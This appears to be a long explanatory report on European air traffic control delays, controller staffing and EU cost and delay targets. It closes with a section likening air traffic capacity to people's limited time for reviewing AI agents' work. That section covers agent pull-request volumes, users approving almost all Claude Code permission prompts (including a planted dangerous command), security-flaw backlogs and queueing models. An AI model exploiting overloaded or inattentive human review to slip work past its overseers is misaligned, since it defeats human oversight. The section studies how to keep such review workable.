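En-route flow management delay, which excludes delay caused by airport limits, doubled in 2018. It fell when the pandemic cut traffic and rose again as traffic recovered. The figures up to 2024 come from the *Performance Review Report* (2025) of the Performance Review Commission, an independent body that EUROCONTROL set up. The last one comes from EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview 2025* (2026).

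| Year | En-route delay per flight (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.88 |
| 2018 | 1.74 |
| 2019 | 1.57 |
| 2020 | 0.33 |
| 2021 | 0.29 |
| 2022 | 1.74 |
| 2023 | 1.80 |
| 2024 | 2.13 |
| 2025 | 1.7 |

The 2024 delay total of 22.4 million minutes was the worst since 2001, and the Commission estimates that it cost airlines €2.8 billion. The percentage changes the Commission gives imply totals of about 17 million minutes in 2019 and 18 million in 2023. The 2025 average implies about 19 million, as does the 2018 average if traffic that year was close to its 2019 level.

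Strikes can dominate a single season. In March and April 2023, industrial action, mainly in France, caused about 3 million minutes of delay, a sixth of that year's total. In most years capacity, staffing and weather matter far more:

| Share of en-route delay | 2024 | 2025 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity and staffing | 52% | 58% | 49% |
| Weather | 36% | 28% | 43% |
| Strikes and equipment failures | 4% | about 6% | 1% (strikes only) |
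| Other causes | 8% | about 8% | 7% |

These shares probably understate the shortage of controllers. In trials completed in 2022, providers reported that staffing was a factor in more than 80% of the delay they coded as capacity or weather. The records also overstate weather delay. If a regulation runs for six hours because of staffing and is then extended for an hour because of a storm, changing the code assigns all seven hours to weather. EUROCONTROL has agreed to add a code for cases where more controllers would have provided more capacity, but the Performance Review Commission regrets the lack of similar progress on weather delay.

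### The centres with the longest delays

The shortage is concentrated in a few places. In 2024, five of Europe's 65 control centres generated 45.5% of en-route delay while handling 10.6% of flight hours. The Commission compared the worst centres' 2024 results with an earlier year. It measured staffing indirectly, in sector hours (one sector open for one hour):

| Centre | Compared with | Traffic | Sector hours | En-route delay |
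|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 2017 | less than 1% lower | −17% | +70% |
| Reims | 2017 | +11% | −6% | +422% |
| Paris | 2017 | −5% | −29% | +418% |
| Budapest | 2018 | +23% | −14% | +726% |
| Marseille | 2019 | +3% | +11% | −27% |
| Athens and Makedonia | 2022 | +20% | +3% | +661% |

Paris and Karlsruhe handled slightly less traffic than in 2017, but had more delay because they opened fewer sectors. The Greek centres opened slightly more sectors, but their traffic grew much faster and the capacity of each sector stayed the same.

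Karlsruhe, which handles high-altitude traffic over much of Germany, had the most delay of any centre in 2024, at 2.9 million minutes. The Commission notes that the centre had fewer staff than in 2017, yet only 3.5% of the delay was recorded under the staffing code, which covers unplanned absences. Its delay fell by 44% in 2025, although EUROCONTROL still described the German shortages as structural.

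Marseille's delay, by contrast, roughly doubled in 2025 to an average of 2.6 minutes per flight, and capacity and staffing accounted for 73% of that delay. EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report October 2025* (2025) attributes much of that autumn's delay to the limited number of sectors available in the centre's eastern group. France's share of all European en-route delay rose from 21% in 2024 to 36% in 2025.

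Providers that hire too few controllers can't fix the shortage quickly. Recruits have to finish basic training and then qualify on the particular sectors of one centre, so a controller from a quiet centre can't fill a gap in Marseille at short notice. The Commission found that some providers had not recruited and trained enough people to keep up with traffic. In *New EU report highlights need for greater investment*, the providers' association CANSO blames EU cost targets for holding back investment in capacity.

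A new control system can make the problem worse for a while, because centres accept fewer flights while controllers get used to it. Munich introduced a new system in 2023 and had 1.1 million minutes of delay that year, about two-thirds of which it recorded under special events and other causes. In 2024 it restored part of the lost capacity, and delay fell by 58%. In France, the upgrade to the 4-FLIGHT system caused some of the delay in March 2026, according to EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026), and in June it was still contributing to delays at Reims, Marseille and Brest, alongside staff shortages.

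### Moving flights instead of delaying them

In the summers of 2018 and 2019, the Network Manager and several providers moved flights away from Karlsruhe and other crowded centres. They sent some through neighbouring countries and capped the altitude of others so that they passed beneath the busiest sectors.

Both measures reduce waiting but increase fuel burn. A detour of 40 nautical miles at 450 knots adds just over five minutes. If the aircraft burns 40 kilograms a minute, a typical rate for a single-aisle jet, it uses about 210 kilograms more fuel. A level cap adds little distance, but jets burn more fuel per mile in the denser air lower down. The measures also shift work to controllers in a neighbouring centre or in the sectors below.

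The average distance flown shows little sign of these detours. Flights covered 2.88% more distance than the shortest path in 2019 and 3.16% more in 2024. The Performance Review Commission attributes an increase of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to the war in Ukraine, which closed a large area of airspace, so the war could account for nearly all of the change. But the measure covers only distance, so it excludes the extra fuel that flights burn under level caps.

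#### Agreeing on reroutes before the storm

Storms make a shortage worse because flights avoiding them crowd into sectors that are already near their limits. For the summer of 2025, the Network Manager and providers agreed in advance on reroutes to take traffic away from forecast storms. EUROCONTROL's *Special #FlashBriefing* (2025) estimates that the reroutes saved at least 720,000 minutes of delay between June and August.

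In 2026, EUROCONTROL extended the approach to capacity shortages. By 2 August it had applied the new procedures to just over 7,350 flights and estimated the saving at 2.02 million minutes, or about 275 minutes for each flight moved, according to EUROCONTROL's *Flash Briefing 2026* (2026). One reroute can save so much because every flight behind it in the queue moves up, or because the centre no longer needs a regulation at all. Even if each detour had added 20 minutes of flying, the total would have been 147,000 minutes, which is small compared with the saving if the estimate is roughly correct.

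#### Planning sectors and protecting the first flights

The Network Manager has also tried to get more out of the controllers that centres already have. Its 2025 plan was the first to list how many sectors each centre would need to open that summer, which gave providers a basis for their rosters. In 2024, the French, Hungarian, Spanish and Italian providers delivered less capacity than they had committed to, at least at some centres. In June 2026, EUROCONTROL reported that the vast majority of providers were keeping their commitments.

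Another priority is each aircraft's first flight of the day, known as the first rotation, because a delay to it can carry over to later flights. First rotations became more punctual in 2025, which EUROCONTROL credits mainly to airlines boarding earlier and closing gates sooner. Lower flow management delay contributed only a little. Connecting passengers were among those disadvantaged, because airlines put punctuality ahead of waiting for them.

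### Record traffic in the summer of 2026

Between June and August 2026, Europe averaged 35,959 flights a day, a record and 2.4% more than the summer before. Flow management delay fell by 17% to 3.3 minutes per flight, of which 2.6 minutes were en route, as Fink (2026) reported in *Eurocontrol meldet Rekordsommer mit weniger Verspätungen*. The average had been 5.4 minutes in summer 2024 and 3.9 in summer 2025. About 681,000 flights, or 21% of the total, were delayed by an average of about 16 minutes.

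Traffic also shifted between countries. War in the Middle East forced about 1,150 flights a day to avoid conflict zones and closed airspace, according to Caribbean News Digital's *Europa registra su verano más intenso en tráfico aéreo* (2026). Traffic fell in Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Türkiye and rose in Greece, Cyprus, Croatia and several of their neighbours. Euronews' *35,959 flights a day* (2026) attributes part of the shift to Europeans choosing holidays closer to home.

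#### Maastricht

Maastricht more than halved its delay, as Orban (2026) reported in *EUROCONTROL’s Maastricht centre more than halves summer air traffic delays*. Traffic was broadly unchanged, at 842,259 flights from May to September, or about 5,500 a day. A small gain in capacity could produce an improvement this large, as it did in the four-sector example.

New recruits are unlikely to have made the difference. The centre was still looking for more than 100 controllers in 2025, according to AVweb's *EUROCONTROL MUAC Handles Record Summer Traffic* (2025), and most people hired that year would have been in training. Wangnick's earlier work there also suggested that extra teams bring little benefit in the densest airspace.

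#### Spain

Spain hired more controllers but still had serious delays. Its provider, ENAIRE (2026), had 79 more controllers than in 2025 and handled a record 8,459 flights on 25 July. Spain generated 17% of Europe's en-route delay in the year to August, up from 13% in 2025, and the Barcelona centre accounted for 11%.

Barcelona's traffic grew by 5% in 2025, and EUROCONTROL's *Flash Briefing Week 27* (2026) attributed Barcelona's problems in 2026 to further growth and staffing. Corry's *Eurocontrol warns of airspace overload around Barcelona for rest of summer* (2026) reported that planners expected high overload there on most days from 17 August to 27 September. More staff nationally will help Barcelona only if enough of them can work its sectors at the busiest times.

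#### Greece

By the start of July, Greek en-route delay was 63% higher than a year earlier, according to the HuffPost Greece article *Eurocontrol* (Μανούρα, 2026). Greek control centres were already short of staff when the Middle East conflict increased their traffic. Greece has hired more controllers, but they need time to train. In the meantime, controllers want stricter advance coordination of airport slots at Athens, which would limit the number of scheduled flights instead of leaving flow managers to delay the excess.

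### How far weather, staffing and planning explain the improvement

Lower weather delay accounts for roughly 0.2 minutes of the 0.5-minute fall in en-route delay per flight. EUROCONTROL put the 720,000 minutes saved in 2025 at 17% of that summer's en-route weather delay, which implies about 1.3 minutes of weather delay per flight. In 2026, weather delay was about 1.1 minutes per flight, or 43% of the 2.6 minutes of en-route delay. Some of this reduction may also be due to better planning, since moving flights away from a storm reduces weather delay too.

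The comparison also overstates the improvement in 2026 because French controllers went on strike on 3 and 4 July 2025. In the matching week of 2026, en-route delay averaged about 98,000 minutes a day, 44% less than a year before, according to EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview 2026* (2026). That week accounts for about 540,000 minutes of the summer's total reduction of roughly 1.4 million, although the strike may not have caused the whole difference. EUROCONTROL also reported that en-route delay jumped by 80% two weeks later, to 11% above its 2025 level. The number of qualified controllers can't have changed much in that time.

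After accounting for weather and the strike, staffing and planning seem to explain only 0.1 or 0.2 minutes per flight of the fall in delay. This understates their effect, because traffic grew. The FAA's estimates for New York implied about 6% more delay for each 1% more traffic. If delay in Europe rose as steeply, traffic growth of 2.4% would have added more than 0.4 minutes per flight, which extra capacity and better planning would have had to offset. The actual effect depends on where traffic grew, and some of the growth was in countries with little delay.

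Delay figures from before the summer are direct evidence of better staffing. In April 2026, delay coded as staffing was 38.8% lower than a year earlier and all en-route delay was 33.7% lower, according to EUROCONTROL's *Monthly Network Operations Report* (2026). Traffic fell by only 1.2%. Even so, by the end of the summer only 45 of Europe's 68 control centres were on track to meet their capacity targets for the year.

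EUROCONTROL estimates that the coordinated weather and capacity measures avoided 3.1 million minutes of en-route delay from May to August and saved about €400 million, as EconoTimes reported. If both this estimate and the one for 2025 are right, avoided delay rose by more than actual delay fell, and the summer would have been worse than 2025 without the new procedures. However, the two estimates cover different measures and periods, and EUROCONTROL is assessing its own work against a hypothetical scenario. The estimated saving is about €129 a minute, close to the standard €127 that the Performance Review Commission uses for the cost of delay, so it probably leaves out the extra fuel that rerouted flights burned.

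The 2025 results are a better test of planning because EUROCONTROL had published a forecast beforehand, based on the capacity plans that providers had agreed by January. It predicted 2.69 minutes of en-route delay per flight, including 0.49 for weather. Weather delay was about 0.48, almost exactly as predicted, but the total was only 1.7. Traffic grew by 4.1% instead of the predicted 5.1%, which would explain some of the difference. The forecast also left out the planned reroutes, which were expected to reduce delay by 0.42 minutes per flight, and the improved capacity plans of February 2025.

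## Setting delay and cost targets for air traffic control providers

An airline crossing a country's airspace has to use that country's air traffic control provider, however long the delays. Agence Europe's *European Commission appoints new Performance Review Board* (2025) describes the EU's performance and charging scheme as economic regulation of these monopolies. The scheme controls what providers charge and sets delay targets, so it affects how much capacity they pay for and how much they declare.

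### The targets for 2025–2029

The European Commission sets EU-wide targets for several years at a time. These reference periods ran from 2012 to 2014, 2015 to 2019 and 2020 to 2024. The current one covers 2025 to 2029, with targets in four areas, which the Performance Review Board's *SES Performance and Charging Scheme* lists:

| Area | Measure | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
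| Capacity | Maximum en-route delay per flight (minutes) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Environment | Maximum extra distance flown | 2.80% | 2.75% | 2.71% | 2.68% | 2.66% |
| Cost | Yearly change in cost per unit of traffic | −1.2% | −1.2% | −1.2% | −1.2% | −1.2% |
| Safety | Maturity of safety management, from A (lowest) to D | | | | | D for managing risks, C for the rest |

The Commission takes advice from the Performance Review Board, a panel of experts that succeeded the Performance Review Body and is separate from EUROCONTROL's Performance Review Commission. National supervisory authorities then draw up plans with local targets, and the Commission can send a plan back if its targets are inconsistent with the EU-wide ones. Local delay targets differ widely. Portugal's falls from 0.30 minutes per flight in 2025 to 0.16 in 2028, according to the European Commission (2025), while France's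 is 0.7 minutes for 2026.

Approval can take longer than a year. Six countries, including France and Germany, submitted a joint plan in October 2024, and the European Commission (2026) was still ruling on it in April 2026. The Performance Review Board published *PRB Opinion n° 1-2026* (2026), on the revised national plans, 14 months after the period began.

En-route delay averaged 1.7 minutes per flight in 2025, nearly twice the target. The Performance Review Commission reported that EUROCONTROL, in early 2025, forecast 1.96 minutes for 2026 and 1.03 for 2029. Those forecasts included 0.49 minutes for weather, so a provider with average weather delay could meet the 2029 target only by eliminating almost all other delay.

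Extra distance in 2024 was 3.16%, above the 2.80% limit for the following year, although the 2024 figure includes countries outside the EU scheme.

### Charges, traffic risk and penalties

Airlines pay for en-route control by the service unit, a measure that combines the distance flown and the weight of the aircraft. A provider sets the charge per unit by dividing its planned costs by the number of units it expects. If it plans to spend €1 billion and expects 20 million units, it charges €50 per unit.

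Airlines and the provider share the risk that traffic differs from the forecast. Under the scheme's standard rule, the provider keeps all of the gain or bears all of the loss on a difference of up to 2%, and takes 30% of the gain or loss between 2% and 10%. If traffic is 5% above forecast and brings in an extra €50 million, the provider keeps €20 million from the first 2% and €9 million from the next 3%. The other €21 million goes back to airlines through lower charges two years later. If traffic is 5% below forecast, the provider bears €29 million of the €50 million shortfall and recovers the rest from airlines.

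Because of these later corrections, a provider's charges can rise even when it has met its cost target. According to the Performance Review Commission, charges rose in 2025 mainly because of inflation and because airlines were still making up for providers' pandemic losses.

Providers can also earn a bonus for beating their delay target or pay a penalty for missing it. The penalties are small. In a June 2026 report on French air traffic control, the Sénat's finance committee put the maximum at 0.5% of the yearly costs in the national plan. France's state-run provider, DSNA, pays just over €7 million a year. It caused 6.6 million minutes of delay in 2025, which cost airlines at least €840 million. The penalty was therefore about €1 per minute of delay, while each minute cost airlines at least €127 on average.

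Many countries also exclude all weather delay from the calculation, although weather accounted for more than a third of en-route delay in 2024. This gives providers a financial reason to attribute delay to weather when staffing also contributed.

Losing traffic can cost a provider much more than the penalty. EUROCONTROL projected that by 2030 DSNA could lose €120 million a year in charges as flights avoid French airspace. About 50 flights a day were due to bypass the Marseille centre in 2026, mainly through Italy and Switzerland. EasyJet told the Sénat that some of its flights between Portugal and Italy were detouring through Algerian airspace.

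### When one more sector pays for itself

A rough calculation shows how much delay an extra sector must prevent to justify its cost. Suppose a centre keeps one more sector open 16 hours a day, all year, with Maastricht's average of 3.3 controllers on duty per open sector. In 2024, employing a controller in Europe cost an average of €153 per hour of control work, according to the Sénat's *Performance du contrôle aérien*, a summary of the same inquiry.

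Controller time = 16 × 365 × 3.3 = 19,272 hours a year

Cost = 19,272 × €153 = €2.95 million a year

Delay needed to break even = €2.95 million ÷ €127 = about 23,200 minutes a year

That is 64 minutes a day, or about four flights delayed by 16 minutes each. In the earlier example of a centre that was one team short, combining two sectors caused 540 minutes of delay in one morning. An extra team would pay for itself if it prevented 43 such mornings a year.

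| Assumption | Yearly cost | Delay needed to break even (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| French controller cost of €141 an hour | €2.72 million | 21,400 |
| European average of €153 an hour | €2.95 million | 23,200 |
| European average, doubled to allow for training, support staff and equipment | €5.90 million | 46,400 |

The Marseille centre caused 3.26 million minutes of delay in 2025. Even at the doubled cost, an extra sector there would need to prevent only 1.4% of that delay to be worthwhile.

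The €127 comes from a University of Westminster study, adjusted for inflation. It covers airlines' direct costs, such as crew, fuel, maintenance and looking after passengers, but not all the indirect effects of delay. It is also an average, and the cost of individual delays varies. A five-minute delay that the crew can make up in the air may cost very little, while a longer one may cause dozens of missed connections.

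The calculation assumes that the extra sector is useful all year, but delay is concentrated in summer. If the centre paid the team all year but needed it on only 100 days, it would have to prevent 232 minutes of delay on each of those days. In very dense airspace, another sector may add almost no capacity. The centre also can't hire a qualified team for next summer, because training takes about three years in most of Europe and five in France.

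The Performance Review Commission similarly found that, across Europe, providing capacity where and when it is needed would cost far less than the delay, fuel and environmental damage it would prevent. It therefore recommends judging providers by total economic cost, which adds the cost of delay to the cost of running the service. In 2025, delay cost about €2.4 billion and running the service cost about €9.5 billion.

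The provider pays for the sector, but airlines receive most of the benefit. At France's average penalty of about €1 a minute, preventing 23,200 minutes of delay would save the provider roughly €25,000, less than 1% of the sector's cost. A provider already paying the maximum penalty might save nothing. Providers can recover the cost through charges if their approved plans include it, but the extra spending makes their cost targets harder to meet.

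### Pressure to raise or lower the declared number

A provider can also reduce its recorded delay by declaring more capacity, without hiring anyone. Suppose 44 flights are due to enter a sector in one hour, and the sector's declared capacity is 40. The centre would normally request a regulation, and some flights would wait. If the provider raises the declared capacity to 44, the delay disappears, but the controllers have to handle four more flights in that hour. Delay targets and complaints from airlines put pressure on providers to raise declared capacity.

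Concern about liability makes providers cautious about raising sector limits. If too many aircraft enter a sector and two collide, the provider and its controllers may have to answer for it in court, whereas airlines bear most of the cost of a limit that is too low. A shortage of staff may add to the caution, because tired controllers can handle less unexpected traffic and supervisors have fewer people to call on if the forecast is wrong.

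There is evidence that some declared values needed correcting, but not that they were generally too high or too low. Maastricht deliberately set its first limit for the Luxembourg High sector too low. Some of the centre's older declared values were higher than the simulated ones and others were lower, and without records of how controllers coped, nobody can tell which values were right.

The Performance Review Commission found that, since 2014, air traffic control providers' combined capacity plans had never been enough to deliver the required level of service, either in the year they were published or in later years.

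#### The dispute over French controllers' hours

In France, the argument is mainly about how many controllers are at work rather than how many flights each sector can take. Under an illegal practice known as "clairances", some controllers left their posts when traffic was light but still counted as on duty. Montor (2026) reported in *Contrôle aérien, retards et grèves, la Cour des comptes tape fort* that France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, criticised the practice in July 2026. A duty roster that includes absent controllers overstates how many sectors a centre could open if traffic picked up. DSNA has introduced badge readers to end the practice, and the auditors want penalties for unjustified absences.

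The auditors also objected that pay rises of 16% between 2023 and 2027 did not depend on performance. A 2024 agreement was supposed to trade higher pay for higher productivity, but The Connexion's *France urged to overhaul air traffic control after delays* reported that the auditors considered progress a "long way" off. DSNA told the Sénat that more flexible working had raised productivity by 7%, but could not give detailed evaluations of the individual measures.

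In 2024, French controllers handled an average of 0.81 flights per controller-hour, compared with 0.98 across Europe. Complex traffic probably does not explain the gap, because French airspace had an average complexity score when the Commission last published such scores in 2019. DSNA, the French provider, spreads its controllers over many small sites and rosters them in fixed teams. Either practice could lower productivity even if every sector's declared capacity were correct, so the gap does not show that France declares too little capacity.

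### Did the cost targets cause the shortages?

Providers say that the EU's cost targets left them unable to invest in enough capacity. In October 2025, CANSO called for more realistic targets so that providers could keep investing. In 2020, Wangnick warned that plans designed to contain costs might not provide enough capacity to meet demand.

The timing gives this argument some support. En-route delay rose every year from 0.53 minutes per flight in 2013 to 1.74 in 2018, so the shortages began before the pandemic disrupted recruitment. Since controllers take years to train, savings early in the decade could have caused delay near its end. The Performance Review Commission adds that the cost of delay in 2024 far exceeded the savings from pressure on unit costs. But traffic was growing too, and delay rises steeply once sectors are nearly full. A better test would compare providers with similar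 traffic growth to see whether those that cut costs more had longer delays later.

The target also applies to the cost per unit of traffic, so it does not necessarily require a provider to spend less. If traffic grows by 2% a year and unit costs fall by 1.2%, total costs can still rise:

1.02 × 0.988 = 1.008, or an increase of 0.8% a year after inflation

That may be enough for a centre with spare capacity. A crowded centre may need more than 2% extra staff to handle 2% more flights, because each additional sector adds less capacity than the one before. A uniform cost target is therefore hardest to meet where new capacity would prevent the most delay.

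The French shortage has other causes. DSNA cut its intake from four classes of 40 trainees in 2020 to two in 2021 and one in 2022 because it expected traffic to recover slowly from the pandemic. Until 2025, the civil aviation authority maintained that its recruitment plan was sufficient. DSNA is also the only major provider in Europe that is still a government department, so limits on state spending and staffing apply to it even though airlines pay for the service. In 2025, its income from charges rose by €303 million, but the national budgets for 2025 and 2026 together removed 20 posts from the planned increase in staff. The government also cut investment that France had promised in its EU performance plan.

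In the Performance Review Body's *Advice on the Union-wide target ranges for RP4* (2023), the chair acknowledged shortcomings in some of the scheme's performance indicators but kept them because nobody had agreed on replacements. The body's detailed advice on costs drew partly on an academic study of inefficiency, which suggests that it thought providers could save money without reducing capacity.

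Airlines tend to blame the providers' performance. The Connexion's *France warned over future flight delay risks* reports that Ryanair responded to the Sénat's findings by urging the French government to speed up reform. ERA, the regional airlines' trade association, reports in *EU adopts Network Performance Plan 2025–2029* that regional airlines had only 3% less delay in 2025 up to September, and that small disruptions are especially costly on their thinly served routes.

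Reorganising work may not provide enough capacity. The Sénat found that some French centres were already fully using flexible working arrangements and still lacked capacity. At Marseille, teams averaged 12.5 controllers instead of the intended 15, so the centre could not open some positions. This supports hiring more controllers. The Sénat recommended recruiting about 60 more a year from 2027, paid for by airline charges.

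Cost pressure probably contributed to the shortages of the late 2010s, but it does not explain why some providers improved in 2025 while France got worse under the same EU-wide targets.

### What protects the declared number

The EU scheme requires providers to meet a safety target and regulators to consider how the other targets could affect safety. However, the safety target measures management procedures, not how many aircraft the controllers handle. Providers answer a questionnaire on subjects such as safety culture and risk management, and national authorities verify the results.

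The first targets were often easy to meet. In 2015, the first year of the reference period, 30 of 31 providers already met the safety culture target, according to the Performance Review Body's *Advice on the Union-wide target ranges for RP4 Annex I* (2023). The Performance Review Body expected a revised questionnaire to cover controller fatigue in more depth and to add questions, without a target, on how safety interacts with delay, cost and the environment. A provider could still score well on every question while one of its sectors had a capacity limit that was too high.

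Accident records can't be used to detect such an error either. Between 2020 and 2023, air traffic management did not contribute to any reported accident involving an aircraft over 2,250 kilograms in the EUROCONTROL area. But accidents are so rare that a sector could operate above a safe level for years without one. The Performance Review Commission has begun to look for risks in flight tracks and in the alerts crews receive to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. These events are more common than accidents, so they could provide earlier warnings.

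Controllers offer more direct protection, since they help check the simulations behind many capacity values and can report an overload. The reports help only if controllers are willing to make them and managers then review the limit. On the day, the Network Manager can't overrule a centre that insists on a regulation.

Published data help outsiders judge a provider's performance. EUROCONTROL's *Air traffic management cost-effectiveness (ACE) benchmarking report (2025 edition)* (2025) uses information that 38 providers must disclose, and the EU publishes performance data every quarter. These data can show high costs, low productivity or long delays, but not whether a provider has met its delay target by overloading its sectors.

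Wangnick proposed that the EU scheme require providers to monitor how often traffic exceeds safe occupancy levels. The Network Manager already receives the flight tracks and sector opening times needed to extend his analysis to other centres. If a provider raised its declared capacity without making the work easier, the records would show controllers handling high numbers of aircraft for more of the time. Regulators would have to compare those numbers with a fixed safety level, because otherwise a provider could remove the excess from the statistics by raising its declared capacity.

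### Funding and incentives in the United States

The FAA has no comparable financial incentive to change its sector limits. Congress sets the agency's budget, which comes largely from taxes on tickets and fuel. The FAA earns no bonus for reducing delay and pays airlines no penalty for causing it. Extra traffic does not automatically give it more money to hire controllers. DSNA is the closest European equivalent because the state controls its spending, but it still operates under EU targets and penalties.

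Congress and airlines press the FAA mostly about schedules and flow rates, as with the LaGuardia exemptions of 2000 and the storm programs of 2007. They have less to gain from pressing for changes to a sector's alert value, because it only triggers a warning and controllers must agree to lasting changes.

The FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates its safety, through separate offices. In the EU, a national supervisory authority oversees the provider. The EU therefore separates provider and regulator more formally, but the FAA's single national method makes it easier to compare how centers set their capacity values.

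## Limiting AI agents' output to what people can review

Air traffic control providers limit flights because controllers have only so much time. In organisations that use AI agents, the people who check the agents' work are also short of time. An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that plans and carries out a task in several steps, such as writing software or searching it for security flaws. One person can start many agents at once, but someone still has to read what they produce.

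### Code changes, permission prompts and bug reports

Most of the evidence comes from software. Programmers propose a change to shared code by opening a pull request, which other programmers review before merging it into the project. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that programmers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month in 2026. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports a monthly average of 43.2 million for 2025, so much of the growth is recent.

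These figures count merged changes, so they don't show how many were waiting. But GitHub notes that reviewing a pull request takes a person about as long as it ever did. Either developers now spend far more time on reviews in total, or many changes get less attention.

The agents' share is hard to measure. Amplifying, which tracks pull requests that carry an agent's mark, counted about 142,000 per weekday from six agents between May and October 2026, of which Anthropic's Claude Code opened about 93,700. The six agents' total is a little over 4 million a month, less than 5% of the number merged on GitHub, but it leaves out changes that people wrote with an agent's help and submitted without a mark.

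Agents also ask for permission to run commands on a user's computer. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably harmless, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects, although they knew someone was evaluating them.

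Users are more critical of whole plans than of single commands, and reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may need correcting more often. Even so, a few larger decisions may be a better use of a reviewer's attention than hundreds of small ones.

Security research has the clearest backlog. Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, including 3,225 it sent without outside review. Maintainers had fixed 629. Anthropic calls human review the step that limits the rate of disclosure.

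### GitHub's limit on open pull requests

On 17 June 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting projects limit how many pull requests one person can have open at a time. The limit applies to contributors without permission to change the code directly. A contributor who reaches the limit must close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards the limit of the person using it. Draft pull requests don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust.

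In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) announced that organisations could manage the limits for all their projects in one place.

The cap applies to each contributor, so it doesn't limit the total. With a cap of three, 50 contributors could still have 150 pull requests open. Projects also choose the number by judgment. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, told fellow developers of the mapping software GRASS that they could pick any value from 1 to 1,000. Karlovská (2026), who had started the discussion, suggested two or three, hoping contributors would then send better work.

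Maintainers of the software projects AutoGPT and Homebrew told GitHub that the limit helped them, and the AutoGPT maintainers said it made them want to review again. GitHub has not published figures on waiting times or missed faults before and after projects adopted the limit.

### Review time as a capacity limit

A limit on the total would have to start from the reviewers' time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the condition for proper review like this:

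V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L is greater than C, some items go unreviewed or each one gets less time than it needs. EUROCONTROL's sector simulations apply a similar condition to each hour of a controller's work.

Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The multiplication is hard to dispute, but someone has to decide how much time a proper review needs, and L has no agreed value for most kinds of work.

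By the same condition, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years if the workload grows by 30% a year. Slowing the growth helps for longer, so Naito proposes limiting the work that enters review in fields such as patents, court filings and scientific publishing, where anyone may submit and mistakes can do serious harm.

#### What patent examiners do with less time

The best evidence on shortened reviews comes from the US patent office, which gives examiners fewer hours per application as their pay grade rises. An examiner of AI inventions gets 45.1 hours at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through these promotions.

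As examiners' time fell by about half, they searched less for earlier inventions. They also made fewer obviousness rejections, which take especially long to prepare. The share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Owners renewed the resulting patents less often and later patents cited them less, which suggests that the additional grants were of lower quality.

Promoted examiners also have more experience, and at the highest grades they work with less supervision. To separate these effects from the loss of time, Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with their own earlier record and controlled for years of experience. Some promotions also cut an examiner's hours without changing their supervision. The office assigns most applications at random within each technical field, so senior examiners were probably not just getting better inventions.

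Patent law makes rushed examiners more likely to approve an application, because they must grant the patent if they can't give a reason to reject it. Code review has no such rule, and a busy reviewer can leave a pull request waiting. Permission requests in Claude Code are more like patent examination, because approving takes one click and the agent can't continue until the user answers.

### Four reviewers and 120 changes a day

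Suppose a company has four reviewers, each with 300 minutes a day for checking agents' work. If it plans to fill only 70% of that time, as EUROCONTROL does with controllers, and each review takes 20 minutes, the team's daily capacity is:

4 × 300 × 70% = 840 minutes

840 ÷ 20 = 42 changes

The agents can produce 120 changes a day, which would take 2,400 minutes to review. Even if the reviewers used every available minute, they could check only 60. To check all 120 in the planned 840 minutes, they would have to spend 7 minutes on each, about a third of the 20 minutes it needs.

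If the company keeps the reviews at 20 minutes, it can either let finished changes pile up or hold tasks before agents start them. The table compares the two options after five working days and 600 requests. When the company holds tasks, it keeps about ten finished changes ready so that reviewers never run out.

| | Let the queue grow | Hold tasks before they start |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 210 | 210 |
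| Finished changes waiting for review | 390 | 10 |
| Tasks not yet started | 0 | 380 |
| Wait for the next finished change (working days) | 9.3 | 0.2 |

Holding tasks back doesn't increase the number of changes people review, and someone who requests a new feature waits just as long for it. But keeping a task on a list costs almost nothing, and the company can reorder the list or delete tasks it no longer needs before paying for agents to do them.

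Finished changes also go out of date while they wait for review, as other people alter the code around them. If each change needs five extra minutes of checking, the team can review only about 34 a day instead of 42, and the queue grows faster. Aircraft in a holding pattern add to controllers' work in the same way.

### Why queues grow before reviewers are fully busy

Companies have reason to leave the other 30% of the reviewers' time free. Items arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others, so a queue forms even when reviewers have enough time on average. Control centres also keep their average traffic well below the limit because arrivals are random.

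Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for a single queue to AI-assisted work:

Average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average review time

Load is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. The variation in review times, c, is their standard deviation divided by their average. In the simplest queueing model, M/M/1, items arrive at random, one reviewer handles them and c is 1. The average wait is then the average review time multiplied by load ÷ (1 − load). If reviews average 20 minutes, the average wait is 47 minutes at a load of 70%, 3 hours at 90% and more than 6 hours at 95%.

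The next table adds three other cases. In the uneven case, nine reviews out of ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes 110, so the average is still 20. The last column changes the M/M/1 case by having four reviewers share one queue.

| Load | Equal review times | M/M/1 | Uneven review times | Four reviewers, one queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 9 | 14.6 | 2.0 |
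| 95% | 9.5 | 19 | 30.9 | 4.5 |

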